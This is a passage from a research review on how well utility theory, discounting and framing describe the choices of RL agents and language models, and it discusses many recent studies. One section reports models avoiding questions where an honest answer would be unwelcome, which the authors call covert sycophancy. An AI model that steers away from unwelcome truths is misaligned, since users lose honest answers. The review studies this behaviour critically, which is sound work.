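Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, built a model in which many exponential "micro-agents" together discounted hyperbolically. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, did something similar with deep networks. In their simplest test, an agent picks one of several paths. Path number i is i² steps long and pays i at the end. In each episode, the agent faces an unknown risk of dying at every step. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.05, path 10 is worth 10/(1 + 0.05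 × 100) = 1.67. An agent with a single discount factor of 0.975, tuned to pick the right path, values it at only 0.80. Across all the paths, the mean squared error was 0.002 for the hyperbolic agent and at least 0.566 for agents with one discount factor.

The results from Atari games were less favourable to hyperbolic discounting. An agent that learned over many horizons and acted on the hyperbolic average beat a strong standard agent in 14 of 19 games. But Fedus and colleagues found no significant difference between this agent and one that learned over the same horizons but acted on an exponentially discounted value. The improvement came from learning over many horizons.

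Animal brains also appear to learn over several timescales. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) recorded from dopamine neurons, which signal the difference between expected and actual reward, in mice that had learned that four odours predicted water after delays of 0.6 to 9.4 seconds. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while others responded nearly as much to the odours for longer delays. In the preprint's analysis of 50 neurons, exponential discount curves fitted individual neurons better than hyperbolic ones. Among 43 neurons also recorded in a second task, discount factors in the two tasks were correlated (0.45), so a neuron's discount factor seems to be partly a property of the neuron itself. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals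 in different parts of the rat striatum also have different time horizons.

These findings make averaging a plausible source of hyperbolic discounting in animals, but the mice were not choosing between rewards, and the delays lasted seconds. The findings are therefore weak evidence about how people make decisions about money they would receive a month later, where mistakes in calculation also affect the shape of the discount curve.

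An agent can weight its timescales differently in different situations. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in small grid worlds to do this with ten discount factors. The best horizon for gathering scattered rewards was 16 to 32 steps, whereas a task with a large prize that disappeared after a time limit needed about 128. The agent adapted to each change of task and collected the large prize in all ten runs, although in about half of them it favoured poorly suited discount factors and often missed some of the smaller rewards. An observer who estimated the agent's patience in one task would have misjudged it in the next, even though the agent was trying to collect rewards in both.

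### Planning inside game-playing networks

Research on game-playing networks shows that some of them plan, though a reinforcement-learning policy could in principle be only a large collection of reflexes. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Nobody had given the agent a model of the game or a search procedure.

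Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the agent's internal activity and predict, for every square on the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. These classifiers did far better than ones that saw only the board. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues edited the internal plan, the agent's behaviour followed the edit. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Its connections encode how each move changes a position, and obstacles send a negative signal back along a planned route, erasing the last few steps and letting an alternative emerge.

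The Sokoban results are good evidence that training can produce an agent that chooses actions based on their long-term effects. They are weaker evidence that such an agent maximises expected utility, because Sokoban has no chance events and only one kind of success, so the agent never has to weigh probabilities or trade one goal against another.

Chess is more revealing because a chess network can contain both a plan and a competing habit. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) showed that Leela Chess Zero's network represents its own future moves in tactical positions, and that these representations affect the move it picks. The experiments followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines.

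Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then found that the network often works out the winning move but plays a different one. They decoded the move that each layer would have chosen. The network solved 23,601 puzzles. In another 8,648, the move decoded from an intermediate layer was correct but the final output was wrong, even though look-ahead was working normally. About 87% of the solutions to these missed puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. Its later layers increasingly favoured safe play, and when Sandmann and colleagues counteracted this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed.

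The network also has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning from any position. In 97% of the missed puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. An agent that maximised its own estimate of winning would have played the correct move, but the network does not evaluate both resulting positions before it moves. In normal use, the engine adds an external search that makes this comparison, so these failures are those of the network playing without search. Playing safe is presumably a good rule in most chess positions, and training rewarded it along with look-ahead. In the missed puzzles the two conflict, and the network plays safe even when it has found a forced checkmate.

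## How well one utility function fits the choices of language models

Researchers have to estimate a language model's utilities from its choices, using the same noisy choice rules that economists apply to people. A chess network has an output that estimates its chance of winning, which an observer can compare with the move it plays, but a language model has no such output for how much it values a horse or a fall in poverty.

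### Fitting utilities to 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the best-known attempt. They wrote 500 short descriptions of things that might happen, such as the model receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10% or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They then estimated each model's utilities in four steps:

1. They showed the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which it would prefer. It had to reply with a single letter.
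2. They asked each question ten times, and also asked it with the outcomes in the opposite order. The share of answers favouring an outcome, across both orders, was the probability that the model preferred it.
3. They gave each outcome a normally distributed utility and looked for the means and variances that best fitted these probabilities.
4. They chose further pairs to ask about, concentrating on outcomes that had close estimates and few comparisons so far, and fitted the utilities again. This avoided asking about all 124,750 possible pairs.

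The model in step 3 is the Gaussian choice rule with a separate variance for each outcome:

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

For example, if a kayak has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and a horse has a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the rule predicts that the model will choose the kayak Φ(0.6) = 73% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility function to the choices of each of 23 models and found that larger models were more consistent. A model choosing at random between each pair would have circular preferences among three outcomes (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) 25% of the time. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out comparisons more accurately for larger models. This was a fairly easy test, since the held-out pairs came from the same 500 outcomes as the pairs used for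 fitting.

Mazeika and colleagues also ran a more demanding test using lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100. They estimated each lottery's utility in the same way as for any other outcome, then compared it with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. The average difference shrank as models grew, including when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the weighted average for the individual candidates. But a small average difference does not rule out choices like Allais's, which depend on how people value certainty.

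Linear formulas could also predict an outcome's utility from a large model's internal activity, almost as well as the fitted utilities could predict its choices. But unlike the researchers who edited the Sokoban agent's plans, Mazeika and colleagues did not edit this activity to see whether the model's choices changed, so it is unclear whether the model uses this information to choose.

Finally, they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This is good evidence that the utilities help predict answers in another format, but nearly 40% of the time the models named something they had ranked lower.

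### What averaging over order hides

Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. When they offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it picked option A in both orders. It consistently took the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns the $3,000 case into an even split, and utilities fitted to the averaged answers predicted held-out choices better.

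This shows that GPT-4o's choices depended on the amount of money, but it is weak evidence of indifference. A model that was exactly indifferent at $3,000 should take the money at $3,100, whereas one that still picked whichever option was labelled A would have a preferential gap. The improvement in fit does not establish indifference either, because averaging over both orders would improve the fit whenever position bias decides close choices, whatever causes the bias.

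Averaging choice rates over the two orders can also make a preference look weaker than it is. Suppose a model prefers X to Y with log-odds of 1, so it would choose X 73% of the time if position had no influence. Suppose also that a bias towards the first option adds 3 to that option's log-odds. The model chooses X 98% of the time when X comes first and 12% of the time when X comes second. The average is 55%, which looks close to indifference. Averaging the log-odds instead gives the correct figure, (4 − 2)/2 = 1.

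The bias matters because a user normally asks a question only once, with the options in one order. Someone who offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car could determine which it chose by listing that option first.

### Tasks that models had to perform

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) criticise the earlier work for asking models about abstract or unrealistic outcomes the models would never face. They tested 20 models from ten developers and had each model start on whatever task it chose.

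In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Three kinds of task were tedious: converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals. The other three were creative, such as inventing metaphors or crossword clues. For the same amount of output, most models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. A simple preference for less work would not explain this difference. The difference was larger in more capable models, although this trend was clear only among models that always reason before answering.

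In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from the website Quora. Wang and colleagues produced the other 20 by letting models write about anything they liked and then generating questions that called for similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to every other category. This is encouraging for the utility model, because what models wrote about freely predicted which questions they chose. However, a language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the others, so the models may partly have been responding to style.

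Models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues report an effect of −310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten. With other features equal, a model would choose such a question over a less awkward one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy because the model avoids the subject instead of flattering the user.

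The third experiment used 180 professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of paid work. Models tended to prefer scientific and technical tasks to those in real estate, retail and finance. They had to begin the task they chose, but Wang and colleagues cut them off without warning after 300 tokens (words or word fragments) to save money.

These choices are better evidence than answers about kayaks because the models have to do the work. It is still unclear whether a long list of temperature conversions burdens a model the way a tedious job burdens a person. Whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly is a separate question.

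Wang and colleagues estimated position bias separately from preferences. The table shows how often a model would pick the first of two equally attractive options, based on some of their estimates.

| Model | Quora-style questions | Professional tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 99.6% |
| Mistral Large | 20% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 55% |
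| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 52% |

Sonnet 4.6 tended to choose the question listed second but the professional task listed first. Fitting a single utility function to these choices by adding a bonus for being listed first would therefore require a different bonus for each kind of choice.

Position bias can also create cycles. A model that always picks the first option effectively chooses at random between each pair if the order is random. Wang and colleagues counted the resulting cycles as real incoherence, reasoning that it does not matter whether position bias or conflicting preferences caused them. Mazeika and colleagues would treat the same behaviour as indifference. Wang and colleagues' approach is more appropriate for predicting what a model will do when someone asks it once, but removing the bias makes sense when estimating how a model ranks outcomes overall.

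### Portfolios and irrelevant options

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured the direction and strength of preferences. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios and to answer immediately with one letter. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how much the return might vary.

Before producing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. With standard settings, it then picks token i with probability proportional to e^(uᵢ/τ), where uᵢ is the token's logit and τ is a setting called temperature. For a choice between A and B, this is the logistic choice rule with β = 1/τ. Buchanan and Foster could therefore read the strength of a preference directly from the logits of seven open-weight models, whose internal workings are public. For the five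 closed models, they estimated it mostly from repeated answers.

The rankings were very consistent after Buchanan and Foster corrected for position. No model favoured a portfolio with a lower return and more risk. Eleven of the models preferred A to C in at least 95.7% of the cases where they preferred A to B and B to C. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 85.7% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

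Their formula for the value of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent, is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here β measures aversion to risk, not the sharpness of choice. It was positive for all twelve models but varied almost fourfold between them. For example, one portfolio might have an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another an expected return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. For Qwen 3 8B, with β of about 0.003, the formula gives these portfolios values of 4.6 and 7.0, and the model chooses the riskier one. For Ministral 3 8B, with β of about 0.011, the values are 3.6 and −1.0, and the model chooses the safer one. Among the open-weight models, this formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the strength of preferences.

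The models did much worse when Buchanan and Foster changed things that should have been irrelevant. When options A and B were the same portfolio, Gemma 4 31B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave nearly all the probability to one letter. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to treating them equally, with a split of roughly 58 to 42. Buchanan and Foster point out that this bias is harmless when the options are identical, but Wang and colleagues also found it when the options were different tasks, where it affects what the model does.

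Buchanan and Foster also added a third portfolio that was worse than both A and B. This should not affect the odds of choosing A over B, but it did in every model. They scored each model from 0 to 1, where 1 means the odds stayed the same. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92, which means the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2. GPT-4o scored 0.30 (a factor of about 6) and Gemma 4 scored 0.12 (a factor of about 15).

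A low score partly reflects how strong a model's preferences are. Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but preferences of different strengths. The score was 0.95 for the weakest preferences and 0.50 for preferences four times as strong. Training can almost remove the position bias, but it does not always make a model less sensitive to irrelevant options. A version they trained to be moderately risk-averse had an estimated β of 0.00456 against a target of 0.0045, and divided its choices almost evenly between identical portfolios. But its score with the irrelevant portfolio was 0.80, worse than the original Llama 3.1 8B's 0.92.

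### A stable ranking with unstable strengths

It may seem odd that a model can rank portfolios almost perfectly while an irrelevant option changes its odds by a factor of 15. But a change in the odds reverses a choice only if the two options were already close. Suppose an irrelevant option divides the odds of A over B by 8:

| Original chance of choosing A | New chance of choosing A |
|---|---|
| 95% (odds of 19) | 70% (odds of 2.4) |
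| 60% (odds of 1.5) | 16% (odds of 0.19) |

A is still preferred in the first case but not in the second. If most pairs in an experiment are far apart, the ranking will look stable and cycles will be rare, even though the strength of each preference changes a lot.

The same reasoning applies to position. The model will favour the same option in both orders if the log-odds between the two options are larger than the position bias; otherwise, the order determines its choice. Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes ranged from a kayak to an asteroid strike, so in many comparisons the preference was probably strong enough that order did not matter.

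This is a problem for any conclusion that depends on how much a model prefers one thing to another. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, calculated exchange rates between lives in different countries. They fitted a curve of the form a·ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country, and concluded that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If the two countries' curves have the same slope a, their values of b differ by a·ln(10) at that rate. Halving this difference would reduce the rate from 10 to about 3 without changing which country the model favoured, so the direction of such a bias is more trustworthy than its size.

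Mazeika and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar when they changed the language, punctuation, wording or option labels, or put the questions inside long software-engineering logs, and they found high correlations. But a correlation does not change if every preference weakens by the same proportion, and it can stay high across a wide range of utilities even if outcomes with similar utilities swap places. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the overall ranking than for the exchange rates.

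### Separating costs from beliefs

Most practical decisions also depend on what a model believes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tried to measure beliefs and preferences separately in medical decisions. The model could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, they asked the model for the probability that the patient had the disease.

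They assumed that a model weighs three costs: a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral. The expected costs of the three actions are

diagnose: (1 − p)·c(false alarm)

rule out: p·c(missed disease)

defer: c(deferral)

Suppose a false diagnosis costs 1, a missed disease costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5. If p is 0.1, the expected costs of diagnosing, ruling out and deferring are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, so the model should rule the disease out. If p is 0.3, they are 0.7, 1.2 and 0.5, so it should defer. If p is 0.6, they are 0.4, 2.4 and 0.5, so it should diagnose. Yamin and colleagues looked for the costs that best explained each model's decisions, and also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often a model's decision was the one with the lowest expected cost.

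| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs fitted when the prompt included its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

Yamin and colleagues call this consistency substantial but imperfect, while Wang and colleagues call it only moderate. "Moderate" seems fairer for the ordinary prompt. In some of the medical problems the models deferred almost every time, and a rule of always deferring would also fit those decisions well. The costs the models stated predicted their decisions poorly.

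The costs also changed with the prompt. If a model had fixed costs, an observer could use them and the model's old beliefs to calculate how much its decisions should improve when it is given the true probability. Yamin and colleagues made this calculation, and the predicted improvements had a weak negative correlation with the actual ones (−0.26). Once a probability appeared in the prompt, the models behaved as if deferring had become more costly. This is a serious failure for the utility model, because the probability should have changed only the language models' beliefs.

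Beliefs seem to be more stable than costs, at least in capable models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three prompts asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision that depended on it. They tested whether a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers.

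For the most capable models, a number inferred from their answers about probability largely predicted when they would act. Using this number, Smolin and Wilder could tell in which of two cases a model would be more likely to act about 80% to 95% of the time. In the best models, a single stated probability provided over 90% of this predictive power. The predictions also remained accurate for a subject area or style of question that they had left out of the fit.

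Twelve of the decisions came in three equivalent versions. For example, a model might be told to act when the probability is above one third, told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points or loses one. An expected-utility maximiser with no aversion to risk should act at the same probability in all three versions. Weaker models often needed to be more confident to take the bet than to act in the other versions. This difference was mostly absent in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

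These findings are compatible with Yamin and colleagues'. In the 12 decisions, Smolin and Wilder told the model what threshold, costs or payoffs to use, whereas under Yamin and colleagues' ordinary prompt the model had to weigh the costs itself. A capable model can apply a stated trade-off to a consistent belief without having a stable trade-off of its own.

A model's beliefs also vary from one attempt to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same patient several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model that makes different decisions about the same patient may therefore have reached different beliefs while its preferences stayed the same.

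### Whether newer models are more consistent

All the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in these experiments now have stronger successors. Mazeika and colleagues' results are the most dated, since the most capable models they tested included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. Buchanan and Foster also tested newer models, but only ones that answered without reasoning first. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic has reported revealed preferences for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Those tests cover only Claude models and five features of a task: helpfulness, harmlessness, difficulty, urgency and how much agency it involves.

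Some evidence suggests that newer models will have fewer cycles. In Wang and colleagues' question experiment, more capable models had fewer cycles (correlation −0.67), and the correlation was only slightly weaker without the models that had strong position bias (−0.60). Models that reasoned before answering also had much less position bias on average, especially on the professional tasks. But on those tasks, the correlation between capability and cycles was only −0.25 among the 13 models without strong position bias, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Much of the apparent improvement on the professional tasks may therefore have come from models being less affected by which task came first.

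## Time preference and framing effects in language models

A language model that ranks tasks or portfolios consistently may still change its ranking when payments are further in the future, or when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. People do both, and researchers have tested language models on many of the same problems used to study people.

### Discount curves

Mazeika and colleagues, who fitted utilities to choices among 500 outcomes, also asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the sum that a model valued as highly as $1,000 now, which gave them a discount curve. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's curve closely, while an exponential function fitted it poorly. The hyperbola's fit improved with model size, and the exponential's got worse.

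Suppose a model values $2,000 in 20 months as highly as $1,000 now, so it gives money 20 months away a weight of 0.5. If it discounts exponentially, the weight halves every 20 months, and the model needs $8,000 to wait 60 months instead of taking $1,000 now. If it discounts hyperbolically, with k = 0.05 a month, it needs only $4,000. The delays in the experiment were therefore long enough to tell the two curves apart.

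Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. A hyperbolic discount curve does not establish this, because it falls very steeply at first if the discount rate k is large. They also left models with inconsistent answers out of the main analysis, so the trend with size applies only to models with usable curves. The hyperbolic shape may also partly reflect mistakes in calculation. Enke and colleagues found hyperbolic curves when people valued shrinking payments that involved no delay, and researchers could easily give language models the same task.

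### Two measures of patience that disagree

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a questionnaire that psychologists use with people. It offers 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later, such as $31 today or $85 in seven days. They used the answers to estimate k, the hyperbolic discount rate per day. The human figure for k comes from the control group in an earlier study of heroin users.

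| | k | Present value of $100 in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0025 | $87 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0016 | $91 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | $91 |
| People | 0.013 | $56 |

On this evidence, the models are several times more patient than people. But Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested the two Qwen models with a second method, keeping the immediate sum fixed and searching for the delayed sum, up to 20 times as large, at which the model switched to waiting. The 4B model had a switching point in 26 of the 27 questions, with a median k of 0.018. The 8B model had one in only eight, with a median of 0.057. Both medians are above the human figure, although that figure comes from the questionnaire and is not strictly comparable. If a single discount function had produced all of a model's answers, the two methods should have roughly agreed.

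Asking the models to reason in writing before they answered changed the results again. The 4B model now had a switching point in only ten questions. It chose $31 today over $620 in seven days, explaining that it could use the money immediately. The 8B model had 12 switching points instead of eight.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked the models to answer as heroin users, who in the original study were less patient than the control group. In this role, the 8B model chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately, and its stated reason was that the delay might help with impulse control. No ordinary discount function fits that choice. The 4B model, in the same role, took $47 today over $924 in 160 days but waited when the later sum was $925. Rios-Sialer and colleagues regard such sharp switches as a sign of incoherence. Any agent with an exact cut-off will switch over a dollar, so a stronger sign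 is that the model's written reasons favoured taking the money today in both cases.

### Rewards that arrive too late

In another experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models 960 investment problems each. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Most problems included a deadline by which the investment had to pay off. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so patient and impatient investors should both choose it. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year payment.

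| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the deadline was between one and five years, the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini all chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time. Most of the small open-weight models were right less than half the time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 split evenly between the options because, with these deadlines, it almost always picked whichever was listed first.

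Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models succeeded by following a crude rule of taking the early payment whenever the deadline was less than ten years away. But the late payment always arrived after exactly ten years, so a model that checked whether it would arrive before the deadline would make the same choices. Moving the late payment to four years would distinguish the two explanations.

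Problems without a deadline give better evidence of what the models prefer. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year payment 96% of the time when it came second and 92% when it came first, so it clearly preferred the larger sum. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figures were 94% and 17%, so its choice depended mainly on the order. GPT-5.4 chose the late payment 62.5% of the time when it was $100,000 and every time when it was $300,000 or more. Waiting for $100,000 is equivalent to earning about 18% a year, and waiting for $300,000 about 33%, so GPT-5.4 answered as an investor who wants a return of roughly 18% might. Describing the scenario differently, for example as a personal choice or a committee's decision, moved some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points.

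Rios-Sialer and colleagues also added a vector to the activity at one layer of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. The reverse vector made short-term answers more likely. The model therefore has an internal direction that influences how much it favours the long term. But the same model picked whichever option came first when it faced a deadline, so having this direction does not mean that it applies a stable discount function.

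### Instructions to be patient

Anyone measuring a model's discount rate also has to consider its instructions. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. They then showed each model eight numbered choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked for the number of the first one where it would choose to wait. From this number they calculated a discount factor, which is higher for more patient answers.

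The two instructions could produce a difference of at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models trained to work through a problem before answering, came close to it. Both also became less patient when told to imagine a national disaster, and more patient in the role of a finance minister. GPT-4o discounted the future more heavily when told to be future-oriented, the opposite of what the instruction asked for. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the same question varied widely.

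A model that follows such instructions has no single discount rate, because the rate depends on the prompt. This is useful in an assistant whose users differ in patience. A model that ignores the instructions does not necessarily have more stable preferences, because it may have misunderstood the task. This is easy to do when the answer must be the number of a question on a list.

### Whether models reverse their plans

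None of these experiments has a model make a plan and revisit it at a later date. They resemble the first day of Halevy's experiment, when participants' choices did not reliably predict who would later change them.

One day's answers are better evidence about a language model than about a person, though, because the inference requires what Halevy calls time invariance, meaning that the same question gets the same answer on any date. A model whose weights stay the same meets this condition, apart from random variation, if it answers in fresh conversations that mention only delays, since the prompt is then identical on every date.

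A model with a hyperbolic discount curve will reverse some of its choices. It may choose the larger, later of two distant payments, then take the smaller one if offered the same payments in a new conversation when the smaller one is due.

This argument does not apply to an agent that keeps records. When the payment falls due, its prompt may include the date, its earlier plan and its reasons for the plan. It might then stick to the plan, like the resolute gym-goer who exercises because she decided to. An experimenter could test this by adapting the Berkeley work experiment. An agent would divide a tedious job between two dates, then divide it again after the experimenter moved the calendar forward. Running the test with and without a record of the first decision would show whether memory keeps the agent to its plan. The experimenter would also have to try several wordings, because a model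 can detect that time has passed only from changes in its input. A reversal might be a framing effect, caused by replacing a date with the word "today".

### Gambles with a calculable answer

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared reasoning models with conversational models, which answer without lengthy reasoning. They gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles, presenting each pair once as possible gains and once as possible losses.

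| Option A | Option B | Expected payoffs as gains |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

Ge and colleagues compared the answers with those of an agent that always picks the option with the higher expected payoff. The correlation with this agent's choices was 0.86 to 1 for three leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and below 0.5 for four conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). It was only 0.14 for the human participants, probably because the problems resemble ones on which people are known to depart from payoff maximisation. Even so, the conversational models did not closely resemble people, as the highest correlation between any of the seven models and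 the human participants was 0.42.

Maximising expected payoff is a special case of maximising expected utility, and a cautious expected-utility maximiser could take the certain $3,500 over the 80% chance of $5,000. A low correlation with the payoff maximiser therefore doesn't show that a model violates expected utility theory.

Ge and colleagues' measure of framing has a similar problem. They count a model as consistent if it reverses its choice when gains become losses, as a payoff maximiser does. But winning $5,000 and losing $5,000 are different outcomes, not different descriptions of the same outcome. The same cautious agent might take the sure gain and also accept the certain loss of $3,500, since both choices avoid risk, and it would then get the lowest possible consistency score on this pair. The conversational models' sensitivity to the order of the options is clearer evidence against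 a single utility function, because changing the order doesn't change the outcomes. The reasoning models' choices hardly depended on the order.

In some questions, Ge and colleagues replaced the probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. All seven leading models became less like the payoff maximiser, but the change was much larger for the conversational models. Asking for a one-sentence explanation made most conversational models more like the payoff maximiser. Asking for a mathematical explanation often had a smaller effect, possibly because a model could choose first and explain afterwards.

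The best evidence about the cause comes from pairs of open-weight models that differ mainly in their later training. In three such pairs, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, the version trained for mathematics or long reasoning came much closer to maximising payoffs. Ge and colleagues suspect that the first stage of fine-tuning matters most, since later stages had no systematic effect. Olmo 3's developers started the conversational version from an early version of the reasoning model, so if Ge and colleagues are right, further training can also weaken a tendency to maximise payoffs.

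Ge and colleagues also fitted prospect theory to the choices, but the results are weak evidence of whether the models have human-like attitudes to gains and losses. When probabilities were stated, they had only six distinct problems from which to estimate four parameters. Their estimate of the curvature of GPT-5.1's value function, 0.87, lies outside its own 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.35.

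### The same outcomes in different words

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) ran a closer equivalent of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem on four topics: an outbreak that threatens 600 people, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each, a safe option saves a third of what is at risk and a risky one saves either everything or nothing. Every topic appeared in both a gain wording, such as "200 people are saved for certain", and a loss wording, such as "400 people will die for certain". Six models answered without reasoning first. In some trials they could first read up to two, three or four information cards on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case.

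The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option when the wording described gains.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

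The corresponding gap among Tversky and Kahneman's students was 50 points, and four of the six models exceeded it when they had no cards. Such a gap violates invariance because only the wording changes, whereas winning and losing $5,000 are different outcomes.

It is less clear that reading more cards made the models less sensitive to wording. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble. With gain wording, the models already chose the safe option at least 83% of the time, so the cards could shift choices towards it much more under loss wording. The cards could therefore have closed the gap between the two wordings by giving models a reason to choose the safe option, without changing how they responded to the wording. The prompt also had a different format when cards were available. Between two and four cards, where the format was the same, the gap shrank in four models and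 grew in the other two, by 30 points in GPT-4o-mini.

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak scenario. When the wording mentioned 400 deaths, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of trials with cards and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. The models may have learned the usual answer to the disease problem, which textbooks often describe, or they may respond strongly to any mention of deaths. The two descriptions of the outbreak may also not be exactly equivalent, since one leaves the number of deaths unstated.

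Small changes in wording also affected the results. Chandramouli and Gernand had another model paraphrase the original scenarios without changing the numbers or switching between gains and losses. Depending on the model, the gap with no cards varied by 7 to 50 points across these versions. An estimate of loss aversion from one version could therefore be badly wrong for another.

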